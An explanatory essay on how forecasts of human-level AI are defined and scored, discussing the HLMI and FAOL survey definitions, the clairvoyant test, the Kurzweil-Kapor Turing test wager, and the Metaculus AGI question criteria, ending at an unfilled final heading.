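# Defining human-level AI for forecasting: systems better at most tasks but not all, untested demonstrations, and computers that contain brain tissue

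## What a forecast of human-level AI has to specify

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what humans can do. People forecast its arrival by naming a year or by giving a probability that it will exist before some year. Government officials, investors and heads of AI laboratories use these forecasts to plan. But the phrase has no agreed precise meaning, so two forecasts of "human-level AI" may be about quite different events.

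*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from the research group AI Impacts, defines the term in its basic sense as AI that can reproduce, approximately, everything a human can do. In one common usage, a machine qualifies if it can do this at any price and speed. In another, it must also be as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations, and this is the version that matters for wages and economic growth. AI Impacts also considers a looser sense, "competitive with a human", which would include a machine with some superhuman abilities and some gaps. This sense is broader than what forecasters of human-level AI have in mind, since companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and even a microscope could qualify.

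Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most common name for AI of broad human-level ability. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. The idea once included physical tasks, and in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. As robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean AI that can do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting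 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in use and treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold.

"Will human-level AI exist before 2050?" looks like a question with a yes-or-no answer. As it stands, nobody could score a reply to it.

### How forecasters keep score

A careful forecaster gives a probability. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes a probability as an encoding of what a person knows. Two people with different information can therefore give the same event different probabilities without either being mistaken. This makes a single forecast hard to fault. Even if the event doesn't happen, someone who said 95% had allowed for a 5% chance of that.

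Forecasters therefore use scoring rules, and the best known is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for the US Weather Bureau. In the version now usual for yes-or-no questions, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 95% scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it does not. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so his numbers are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

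Squaring the error removes any reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

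Ten forecasts are little evidence for judging a forecaster, and a question about 2050 provides only one, which can't be scored for decades. In *Save 2050*, a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest provisional scores based on interim indicators and comparison with other forecasters. These would shorten the wait, but the more basic problem is that all these methods need a specified event, and the Brier formula needs a value for the outcome o.

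Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event happened, and on what date. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the online forecasting platform Metaculus, tells question writers to define their terms even if it seems pedantic, to work out borderline cases in advance, and to name a fallback in case a data source disappears. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling a cultured-meat product at a menu price under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the wording did not settle what "regularly sell" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and the parties had to bring in an arbiter. "Human-level" is much vaguer than "restaurant", and *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term.

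### The clairvoyant test

A question is well defined if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it means.

The test comes from decision analysis, the formal study of important decisions, which developed around Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, used it when interviewing experts to turn their judgments into probabilities. The 1972 conference version, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), uses the price of wheat in 1974 as an example. Before giving the price, a clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the buyer's or the seller's price was wanted. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein thought the closing price of durum wheat at the Chicago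 Commodity Exchange on June 30, 1975 was clear enough, though it leaves out the quantity. The 1978 manual by Staël von Holstein and Matheson specifies 10,000 bushels but leaves out the kind of wheat. The exchange's trading rules would presumably fill either gap, but no institution maintains such rules for human-level AI.

Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, described the clairvoyant as a person with access to all future newspapers and the readings of all physical devices. In later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant has no judgment. Suppose the clairvoyant looks at the end of 2049 and sees software that outdoes lawyers, programmers and mathematicians, and robots that still cannot rewire an old house. The clairvoyant knows every fact but cannot say whether human-level AI exists, because that requires a judgment about what the term means. Metaculus, which credits the clairvoyant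 test to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gives an example of a question that fails in a similar way: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" It suggests replacing such a question with several specific ones.

A forecasting question must pass the test, but it also needs resolution criteria that ordinary observers will be able to check. "Will any laboratory secretly hold a system that meets the following standard?" might pass because a clairvoyant would know about secret systems, but the people who have to settle the question in 2050 could not check.

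### Two people who agree and report different numbers

An unclear question causes problems well before anyone tries to resolve it. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, hold identical views. Both give a 95% chance that by 2050 AI will beat professionals at 90% of desk tasks, and a 60% chance that it will beat people at every task, including manual ones. These figures are consistent because any AI that met the second standard would also meet the first.

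Someone now asks them whether human-level AI will exist before 2050. Ana takes the phrase to mean the desk-task standard and says 95%, while Ben takes it to mean every task and says 60%. The gap of 35 percentage points comes from their different definitions, though a reader might wrongly attribute it to different views on computing power or robotics.

Suppose that by 2050 AI has passed the desk-task standard and electricians are still better than any robot. The Brier scores then depend on which reading the person settling the question happens to share:

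| Reading used at settlement | Did the event happen? | Ana (95%) | Ben (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats professionals at 90% of desk tasks | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Beats people at every task | No | 0.9025 | 0.36 |

Ana looks far better than Ben on one reading and far worse on the other, even though they believed the same things. If the questioner had asked about each standard separately, Ana and Ben would have given matching answers to each question and earned the same scores, whatever happened.

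Two people may also seem to agree because both say 60%, even though they mean different events.

Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is forecasting what a system can do and the second is forecasting its effects. They think definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing when the definition is held fixed. But nobody can tell how much two forecasters really disagree until both have answered the same question.

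### The choices every definition makes

AI Impacts raises several of the choices below, and the others come up when one imagines having to decide whether a forecast came true. If a definition leaves one of these choices open, each reader of the question has to make it. Even careful schemes have gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in 2023, but according to Scientific American, their paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many a general system must master, or how to measure human skill for comparison.

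- Which tasks count. The set might be desk work, or all paid work including plumbing and nursing, or something much narrower such as AI research. Hardly anyone requires the machine to look like a person.

- Which human the machine must match. Among the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect, one sets the bar at a typical human in most professions and another at the best professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks. There is also the matter of how close the match must be. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing every hairdresser with haircuts that are slightly worse and far cheaper. If that falls short, AI could replace all human workers without ever becoming human-level. If it qualifies, it is hard to say how bad a haircut may get.

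- How many of the tasks. "Every", "90%" and "most" are very different bars. Some customers will always prefer a human waiter, and AI Impacts thinks it would be too strict to withhold the label for that reason. Any figure below 100% also needs a way of counting, for instance by occupation, by hours worked or by wages paid.

- What cost. A system that does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year might count as a scientific achievement and would replace nobody.

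- What help from people. Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the point when "unaided" machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Without some such word, a system whose every result an engineer has to check might qualify.

- Built, or merely possible. A forecast may concern what someone could build, what a laboratory has built, or what customers can buy. The gaps between these can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They doubt that AI will be as slow, since software spreads almost at once.

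- What evidence. The criteria could accept a developer's announcement, or require a public test, an outside examination or a change in economic statistics. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems, can establish that a system does well at narrow tasks. Sarma and colleagues think broad ability in the real world may be hard to verify in a laboratory at all.

- What hardware. The words "systems" and "machines" in the definitions above leave open whether a device may contain living tissue.

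- Which date counts. A laboratory might finish a system in November 2049, announce it in January 2050 and submit it to testers that summer. Metaculus requires the date to appear in the question, but the author must still say which of these events has to fall before it.

How to classify three hard cases depends on particular items on the list. The first is partial superiority, where a system is much better than people at most tasks and worse at some. Whether it counts as human-level depends on which tasks the forecast specifies, how many, and which human it uses for comparison. The second is an untested demonstration, a capability that its developer has shown or announced but that no outsider has tested under agreed conditions. Its status depends on the rules on evidence, availability and date. The third is a biohybrid computer, in which living neurons and electronic hardware process information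 together. The hardware clause, if there is one, determines whether it counts.

Specifying every item makes a forecast question easier to settle, but it may also move the question further from what people wanted to know. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, which favors events that are easy to look up. Sarma and colleagues argue that "reaching AGI" cannot be resolved cleanly, so forecasting platforms have to substitute something narrower. Narrower targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys that ask about broader ones.

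Forecasters hold four main views on how to handle this trade-off. Some think machines must beat humans at every task, as in the survey definition of HLMI. Others think a fixed list of tests should decide, as in Metaculus's AGI questions. Some would leave the verdict to judges, and others think forecasters should drop the phrase "human-level AI" and predict something easier to observe.

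## The view that machines must beat humans at every task

If machines must beat people at every task, nobody has to decide which tasks a machine may fail, or how many. The rule also makes it easy to show that human-level AI has not arrived, since one task that people still do better is enough.

The strict standard also marks an economically important point. Employers have a reason to hire people as long as machines are worse or more expensive at something people want done, but that reason mostly disappears once machines are better and cheaper at everything. Someone planning pensions or schools for 2050 may care more about when that happens than about when software outperforms lawyers.

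The best-known definition of this kind is the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016.

### What HLMI and FAOL require

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told survey respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

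- "Unaided" excludes machines that need people to check their work.

- "Machines" is plural. A surgical robot, a legal program and ten thousand other specialized devices could meet the standard together, so HLMI does not require any single system with general intelligence.

- "More cheaply" sets the limit on cost at a human worker's pay. AI Impacts, on a page last updated in 2022, observed that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person. This suggests that the cost condition might add only a short delay, though AI Impacts thought the exceptions made any estimate unreliable. The bar also moves with wages, since a worker who accepts less pay is harder to undercut.

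- "Feasibility, not adoption" means that HLMI could exist while people still hold nearly all the jobs, for instance because licensing laws protect them or firms are slow to buy the machines.

Defining HLMI by what is feasible makes it harder to settle whether it has arrived. If nobody has built the machines, even a clairvoyant would have to judge whether somebody could have. In the survey's narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to. The HLMI definition has no such time limit.

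The definition exempts jurors, but it does not specify whether priests, nurses or professional chess players are exempt too, or whether machines must beat the average worker or the best one.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to occupations. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The jury exemption and the instruction about feasibility also apply.

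The two events should happen at nearly the same time. A job such as plumbing consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in any job. FAOL could lag a little if combining tasks into a whole job is itself difficult, but it is hard to see why it would lag by decades.

### The 2023 survey as an experiment on wording

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organizers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They had 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. In October 2023, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

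Each person was randomly assigned questions. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the FAOL question received 774. Because random assignment made the two groups alike on average, a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The "median year" that people quote from the survey is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

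| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Besides the different definitions, they note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and that only the FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular jobs.

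The assumption about science can hardly be the whole explanation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data, and his figures for the original method show FAOL reaching 20% in 2051, when HLMI has already passed 50%. If respondents had the same event in mind and their answers differed only because of possible disruption, they would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent the event by 2051, since a chance above 40% of avoiding one would be enough to put FAOL over 20%. Few researchers are likely to think such a disruption that probable.

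The earlier questions look like a better explanation. The FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just named such an occupation will probably use it to date the automation of all occupations. Someone who reads "every task" without answering those questions first may think about the general progress of AI and give a date for a less demanding milestone than the one described. AI Impacts could test this by first asking HLMI respondents which task they expect to be automated last.

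Some respondents may also have misread the question. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", although the survey told respondents to disregard adoption. If specialists can misread it that way, some respondents probably did too. Others may have pictured desk work when they read "tasks" and physical work when they read "occupations".

### Asking for years or for probabilities

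The survey also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half saw fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the chance that the event would happen within each. Both halves used the same definition of HLMI, but the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed periods.

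Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show how the two effects combine. These are the median responses, counted from 2023:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 50 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 70 | 100 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Depending on which cell of this table a journalist used, they could report that AI researchers see a 90% chance or a 10% chance of machines outdoing people at everything by 2073. Both figures come from members of one profession, surveyed in the same month about events whose definitions are nearly equivalent.

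The earlier dates get more attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

His remedy is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight. Using medians instead of averages, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes it harder for readers to choose the number they like. But if the two groups were thinking of different events, the pooled curve is not a forecast of either, and nobody could score it. The curve also hides a lot of disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of the pooled forecasts ranged from 1% to 60%.

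Grace and colleagues write that averages of many rough guesses can be accurate, but that the large effects of small changes in wording are evidence against relying on any one average from the survey. That seems right. The survey is good evidence that researchers were very uncertain, but it only weakly supports 2047 in particular.

### A looser wording, and later surveys

Relaxing the definition should give an earlier date, or at least no later one, because machines can't beat people at all tasks before they beat them at 90% of tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey with a looser standard. Respondents estimated when machines would "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter HLMI wording of 2016 under the same method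 of analysis.

So the forecast date for the easier event was two years later than for the harder one. The comparison is loose because the surveys were three years apart and had different respondents. Zhang and colleagues also put the strict wording to 49 people who had taken part in 2016, and their 50% date was 2076. That is later than 2060, as expected for a harder event, but 49 people are too few to show much. As in the AI Impacts surveys, asking people for the year at which an event reaches a given probability produced earlier dates than asking for its probability by a given year.

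All these forecasts are now old. Respondents in October 2023 had seen one year of ChatGPT, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in an October 2025 *FAQ* about its methods that the results were "coming soon", but its blog still had no post about them in May 2026. Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 survey as the latest large one in early 2026.

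Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a smaller survey from 2025, mostly of junior AI professionals, in which half expected HLMI by 2030. The difference from 2047 may reflect two years of progress or a more optimistic group, and the two surveys aren't enough to tell which. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so their short-term accuracy doesn't help show who is right.

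### Does the definition date the event too late?

Machines do not acquire all human abilities at the same rate. AI Impacts argues that if a machine must be at least as good as a person at every task, it will be much better at many tasks by the time it catches up on the last one. The first system to count as "human-level" under this definition is therefore likely to be superhuman.

Under this definition, HLMI arrives when machines first beat people at the last remaining task, and progress on the other tasks does not affect the date. If software surpasses people at desk work in 2030 and robots surpass people at house wiring in 2060, HLMI arrives in 2060, after machines have been better at desk work for thirty years.

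The number of tasks that machines are slow to master also matters. Suppose there are 20 such tasks, and machines have a 95% chance of beating humans at each one by 2050. If the chances are independent, the probability that machines beat humans at all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The probability would be higher if one advance in robotics solved many of the tasks together. A forecaster can therefore be very confident about each task and still doubt that HLMI will arrive by 2050.

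*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much sooner AI may succeed at most tasks than at every task. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70%, and if the trend continues, the success rate on most text-based tasks will be 88% to 97% by 2030.

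This is a much lower bar than HLMI. The study counted work of minimally sufficient quality as a success, even though such work may fall well short of a good professional's, and it left out physical tasks. Mertens and colleagues found broad, steady improvement in text-based work, with few sudden jumps, so the last text-based tasks may not trail far behind the rest. Any long delay is more likely to come from physical tasks.

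AI Impacts argues that the first HLMI would be far ahead of people at many tasks. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, in which the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The first HLMI could still be only just ahead at the tasks machines took longest to master.

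The objection is serious for anyone who uses forecasts to prepare. AI Impacts itself warns that predictions about human-level AI may start to apply before any system technically qualifies. Large job losses or much faster scientific research could come years before HLMI, and a government that waited for HLMI before preparing would then be too late.

Defenders can reply that HLMI was meant to mark the end of a process rather than the beginning of these changes. At that point, employers no longer need people for anything apart from the exempt cases. On this view, someone who wants to know about job losses or faster research should ask about those directly. This is a good defense of HLMI as one question among several, but it does not help a forecaster who has room for only one, or a reader who takes "human-level AI: 2047" to mean that little will happen before then.

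### Must a machine do what no person can?

It seems odd to require a "human-level" system to beat humans at every task, since no human can do every task well. A good surgeon usually cannot fly an airliner, and nobody has time to learn every trade.

The reply is that a question about labor should compare machines as a group with workers as a group, as HLMI does. Employers hire a surgeon for one job and a pilot for another, not one person who can do everything. People become economically unnecessary only when machines can replace both the surgeon and the pilot.

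That answers the objection to the event but not the one to the name. The term "high-level" avoids the problem, and Zhang and colleagues kept it for the strict definition while calling their looser one "human-level". But Grace and colleagues discuss HLMI under a heading about "human-level performance", and others repeat the HLMI date as a forecast of human-level AI. Readers may then imagine something like an artificial colleague with about the same range of abilities as one capable person. Such a system could exist long before HLMI, and the survey included no question about when it would arrive.

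The two thresholds might still be close together. If a machine could learn any occupation to a professional standard, its owner could copy it and train each copy for a different job. Once the copies outperformed the professionals at lower cost, they would jointly meet the HLMI standard, though no single copy could do every job. The timing would depend on how fast the copies learned and whether suitable robot bodies existed. A machine that had one person's range of skills but lacked this ability to learn could remain far short of HLMI for decades.

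## The view that a fixed list of tests should decide

A fixed list of tests removes the need to compare machines with people at everything. Whoever writes the list chooses a few tests in advance and defines the arrival of human-level AI as the day a machine has passed them all. Forecasters who mean different things by "human-level" can still predict the same event, and anyone can check whether it happened.

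A list written in advance should also prevent people from changing the standard once a machine has met it. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay, describes how this usually happens. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Once people understand how the program works, they decide that the test never required intelligence. This happened with chess, but a forecaster who said in 1980 that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000 was still right, whether or not people now think chess requires intelligence.

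### The Kurzweil-Kapor wager

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The test comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. Judges hold typed conversations with people and with a computer, and the computer passes if the judges cannot reliably tell which one it is. Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives rules for both.

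A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone, and the third member is supposed to hold a middle position. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories. The computer must then meet two conditions:

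- At least two of the three judges conclude that it is human.

- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

The ranking condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a computer converses so well that the judges can only guess, so each ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one a machine. The computer would meet both conditions only about 56% of the time (9 times in 16), because it has to finish in the top half of the field. A perfect imitation of a person does that about half the time, and ties count in the computer's favor.

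The rules require at least three such trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. With three trials, the perfect imitator has a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two, and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee will have to choose among these thresholds, and its choice could determine who wins.

Kurzweil and Kapor can also change the rules by agreement if they turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. If either man is unavailable, the committee can make the changes. This seems sensible for a bet that runs for 27 years, but it means the criteria are less fixed than they appear.

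In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people they were human. That does not settle the wager, which requires a session under the committee's rules. Kurzweil can call a session before 2029 if he provides or raises the money. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning.

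### The two Metaculus questions about general AI

Forecasts of AGI in the press often come from two Metaculus questions, each consisting of four tests. Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The harder one drops the word "weakly".

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions and try to expose the machine |
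| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

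The Winograd challenge tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar is no help. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy. The weakly general tests are tasks that a typical college-educated person can do easily, while the general tests are tasks that at least some people can do.

In both questions, a single "unified" system has to pass all four tests. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its answers on an exam, or to identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car. A developer therefore can't pass by bundling four specialized programs. HLMI, by contrast, allows any number of specialized machines to meet the standard jointly. People could still disagree about whether some systems are unified, such as a language model that writes its own game-playing program and then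 reports on how the program is doing.

If no demonstration or developer's statement settles the general question, the question's author and two AI experts can decide it by majority vote.

The Metaculus question's criteria have changed. The version in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market site, requires at least 75% in every exam subject as well as a 90% average. By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded the text, the 75% minimum was gone. The change probably makes little difference to the date when the criteria will be met, but people who made a forecast under the old wording and have not updated it now have a forecast of a slightly easier event.

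These are the median forecasts at several recent dates:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| After November 10, 2026 | | April 15, 2030 |

The last figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Forecasters brought their date for general AI forward by more than two years between June and October 2026. They also disagreed a great deal, with the middle half of the forecast in late October running from March 2028 to October 2036.

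### Why the easier question is still open

In late October 2026 Metaculus still had not resolved the weakly general question, although most of its tests look easy for current models. In notes written soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially trained version could pass the first three. Blockchain News reported on a February 14, 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who counted the language and mathematics tests as passed by older models and only the Atari game as remaining.

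Forecasters have had this problem before. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 18, 2025. One bettor bet "no" because the criteria included *Montezuma's Revenge* and required a unified system. The Metaculus question was still open after the forecast date.

The game is probably the main obstacle, but a current system might be able to learn it. Someone would have to run the test, and an AI company gains little from showing customers that its newest model can play a video game from 1984. A specialized game-playing program would not count, because the same system must also take the mathematics exam.

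A less noticed problem with the SAT test is its requirement that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which surely contains more than ten, so a model could get every answer right and still fail this requirement. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check.

So the question may be open because nobody has tested one system on all four items under the stated conditions, rather than because AI lacks the abilities. Some forecasters seem to think so. In late October 2026 they still put about a quarter of their probability on dates before September 23, 2026. Part of this may come from forecasts that people never updated. But forecasting a past date also makes sense if an existing system might turn out to qualify, because the rules of the general question date the event to the first public description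 of the system, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later.

### An exam against three graduate students

The oldest of these Metaculus questions, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), uses one exam instead of a list of skills. It opened in December 2016, and in November 2025 forecasters put the chance of parity at 96%.

Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reproduces the procedure. Three expert interviewers examine a machine and three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. All four get the same questions over two hours. The interviewers choose questions that should favor the humans, and they may make up new ones as they go. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing who wrote them.

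This exam fixes the procedure but not the questions, so the questions can't leak into training data beforehand, and the interviewers can target whatever the machine is worst at. But the result depends on how well they know its weaknesses. The exam also covers only what people can do over an electronic connection, so a machine could reach "parity" without being able to do physical tasks such as tying a shoelace.

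The rule on internet use is out of date. It lets the students and the machine use the internet as long as they do not consult other people. In 2016 that meant looking things up. Today a student could paste each question into a chatbot, and the exam would compare one AI system with another. To prevent this, the Manifold market adds that nobody may consult other AI systems and that the examiners should try to hide AI answers that appear in search results.

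If nobody holds the exam, the market pays out according to its author's estimate of whether an existing system could have passed. Bettors who wanted an objective test would then have to rely on one person's judgment.

### Tests that machines pass without the ability behind them

Critics of checklists object that people choose tests because they are easy to score, and that these proxies for the ability one cares about are often unexpectedly easy for machines. *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed in 2023 while lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that a practicing lawyer needs. The essay attributes this to the same features that make such exams convenient. The exam booklet contains everything a candidate needs to know about a case, whereas a lawyer's client may leave out the most important fact.

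The Winograd challenge is a clear case because its designers were trying to prevent this. They wanted questions that a program could not answer by using statistics about which words tend to occur together. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better on the challenge than anyone had expected.

A program can also meet a loosely worded test by accident. If the test had been the first published book by a computer, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* would have met it. A simple program called Racter produced this 120-page collection of stories, aphorisms, poems and imagined conversations in 1984, and it attracted interest only because a computer had written it.

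Defenders of checklists can answer by making the tests adversarial, with an examiner who looks for the machine's weaknesses. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test) (2023)* argues that the Turing test was the hardest of the four weakly general items for this reason. The other three tests stay the same however the machine answers. This is a good reply if the examiners are competent, but incompetent judges let some programs "pass" the Turing test as early as the 1960s.

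Another answer is to test real work, but this is also difficult. *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can complete. As AI improves, people will use it to clear the requests it can handle, leaving only those it can't. The measured share would stay near zero however good AI became. Freelance job sites have the same problem. The essay's author thought only two of its milestones met every condition: doing very well on the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is an odd choice because, much like the bar exam, it puts all the necessary information on the page.

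The laundry test is better than the Metaculus model car test because the robot has to work in several houses that its developers have never seen. The model car test requires only one demonstration, so a developer could train a robot for months on that kit alone, and the robot might then be unable to assemble a bookcase.

A checklist can also lead to the opposite mistake, where an ability that exists is counted as missing. The 2016 AI Impacts survey included writing good Python code as a milestone. According to a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts counted this as not achieved. The wording required a particular kind of neural network, and the systems that could write the code worked differently.

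Neither mistake prevents anyone from scoring the forecast. If the question is whether one system will pass four tests, a system that passes them makes the answer "yes", even if it is useless for anything else. The result becomes misleading when someone reports it as the arrival of AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* shows a 76% chance that the market's author would not call the system that settles the general question AGI. Only seven people had traded in it, so the number is weak evidence, but that outcome is a real possibility.

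### Tests that go out of date

The Loebner Prize no longer takes place. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous", when its median forecast was July 2031. The weakly general question remained usable because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal. Metaculus staff then had to work out what type that was, partly from transcripts in which past judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions.

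Loose wording like this is the usual way to deal with tests that become outdated. The general question accepts a Turing test that is "sufficiently similar" to the one it describes, if Metaculus administrators consider it well designed, and it accepts an equivalent of the model Ferrari in case the kit goes out of production. The Kurzweil-Kapor wager relies on its committee for the same purpose.

These provisions are worth having, because without them a question can become impossible to settle. But each one leaves part of the decision to somebody's judgment, which the list was supposed to avoid, and if there are too many, forecasters end up predicting what a few administrators will think.

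The problem is worse for longer-range forecasts. The weakly general question is less than seven years old, and at least two of its four tests are already hard to apply as written. A question about 2050 has to remain usable for more than three times as long.

### The headline and the fine print

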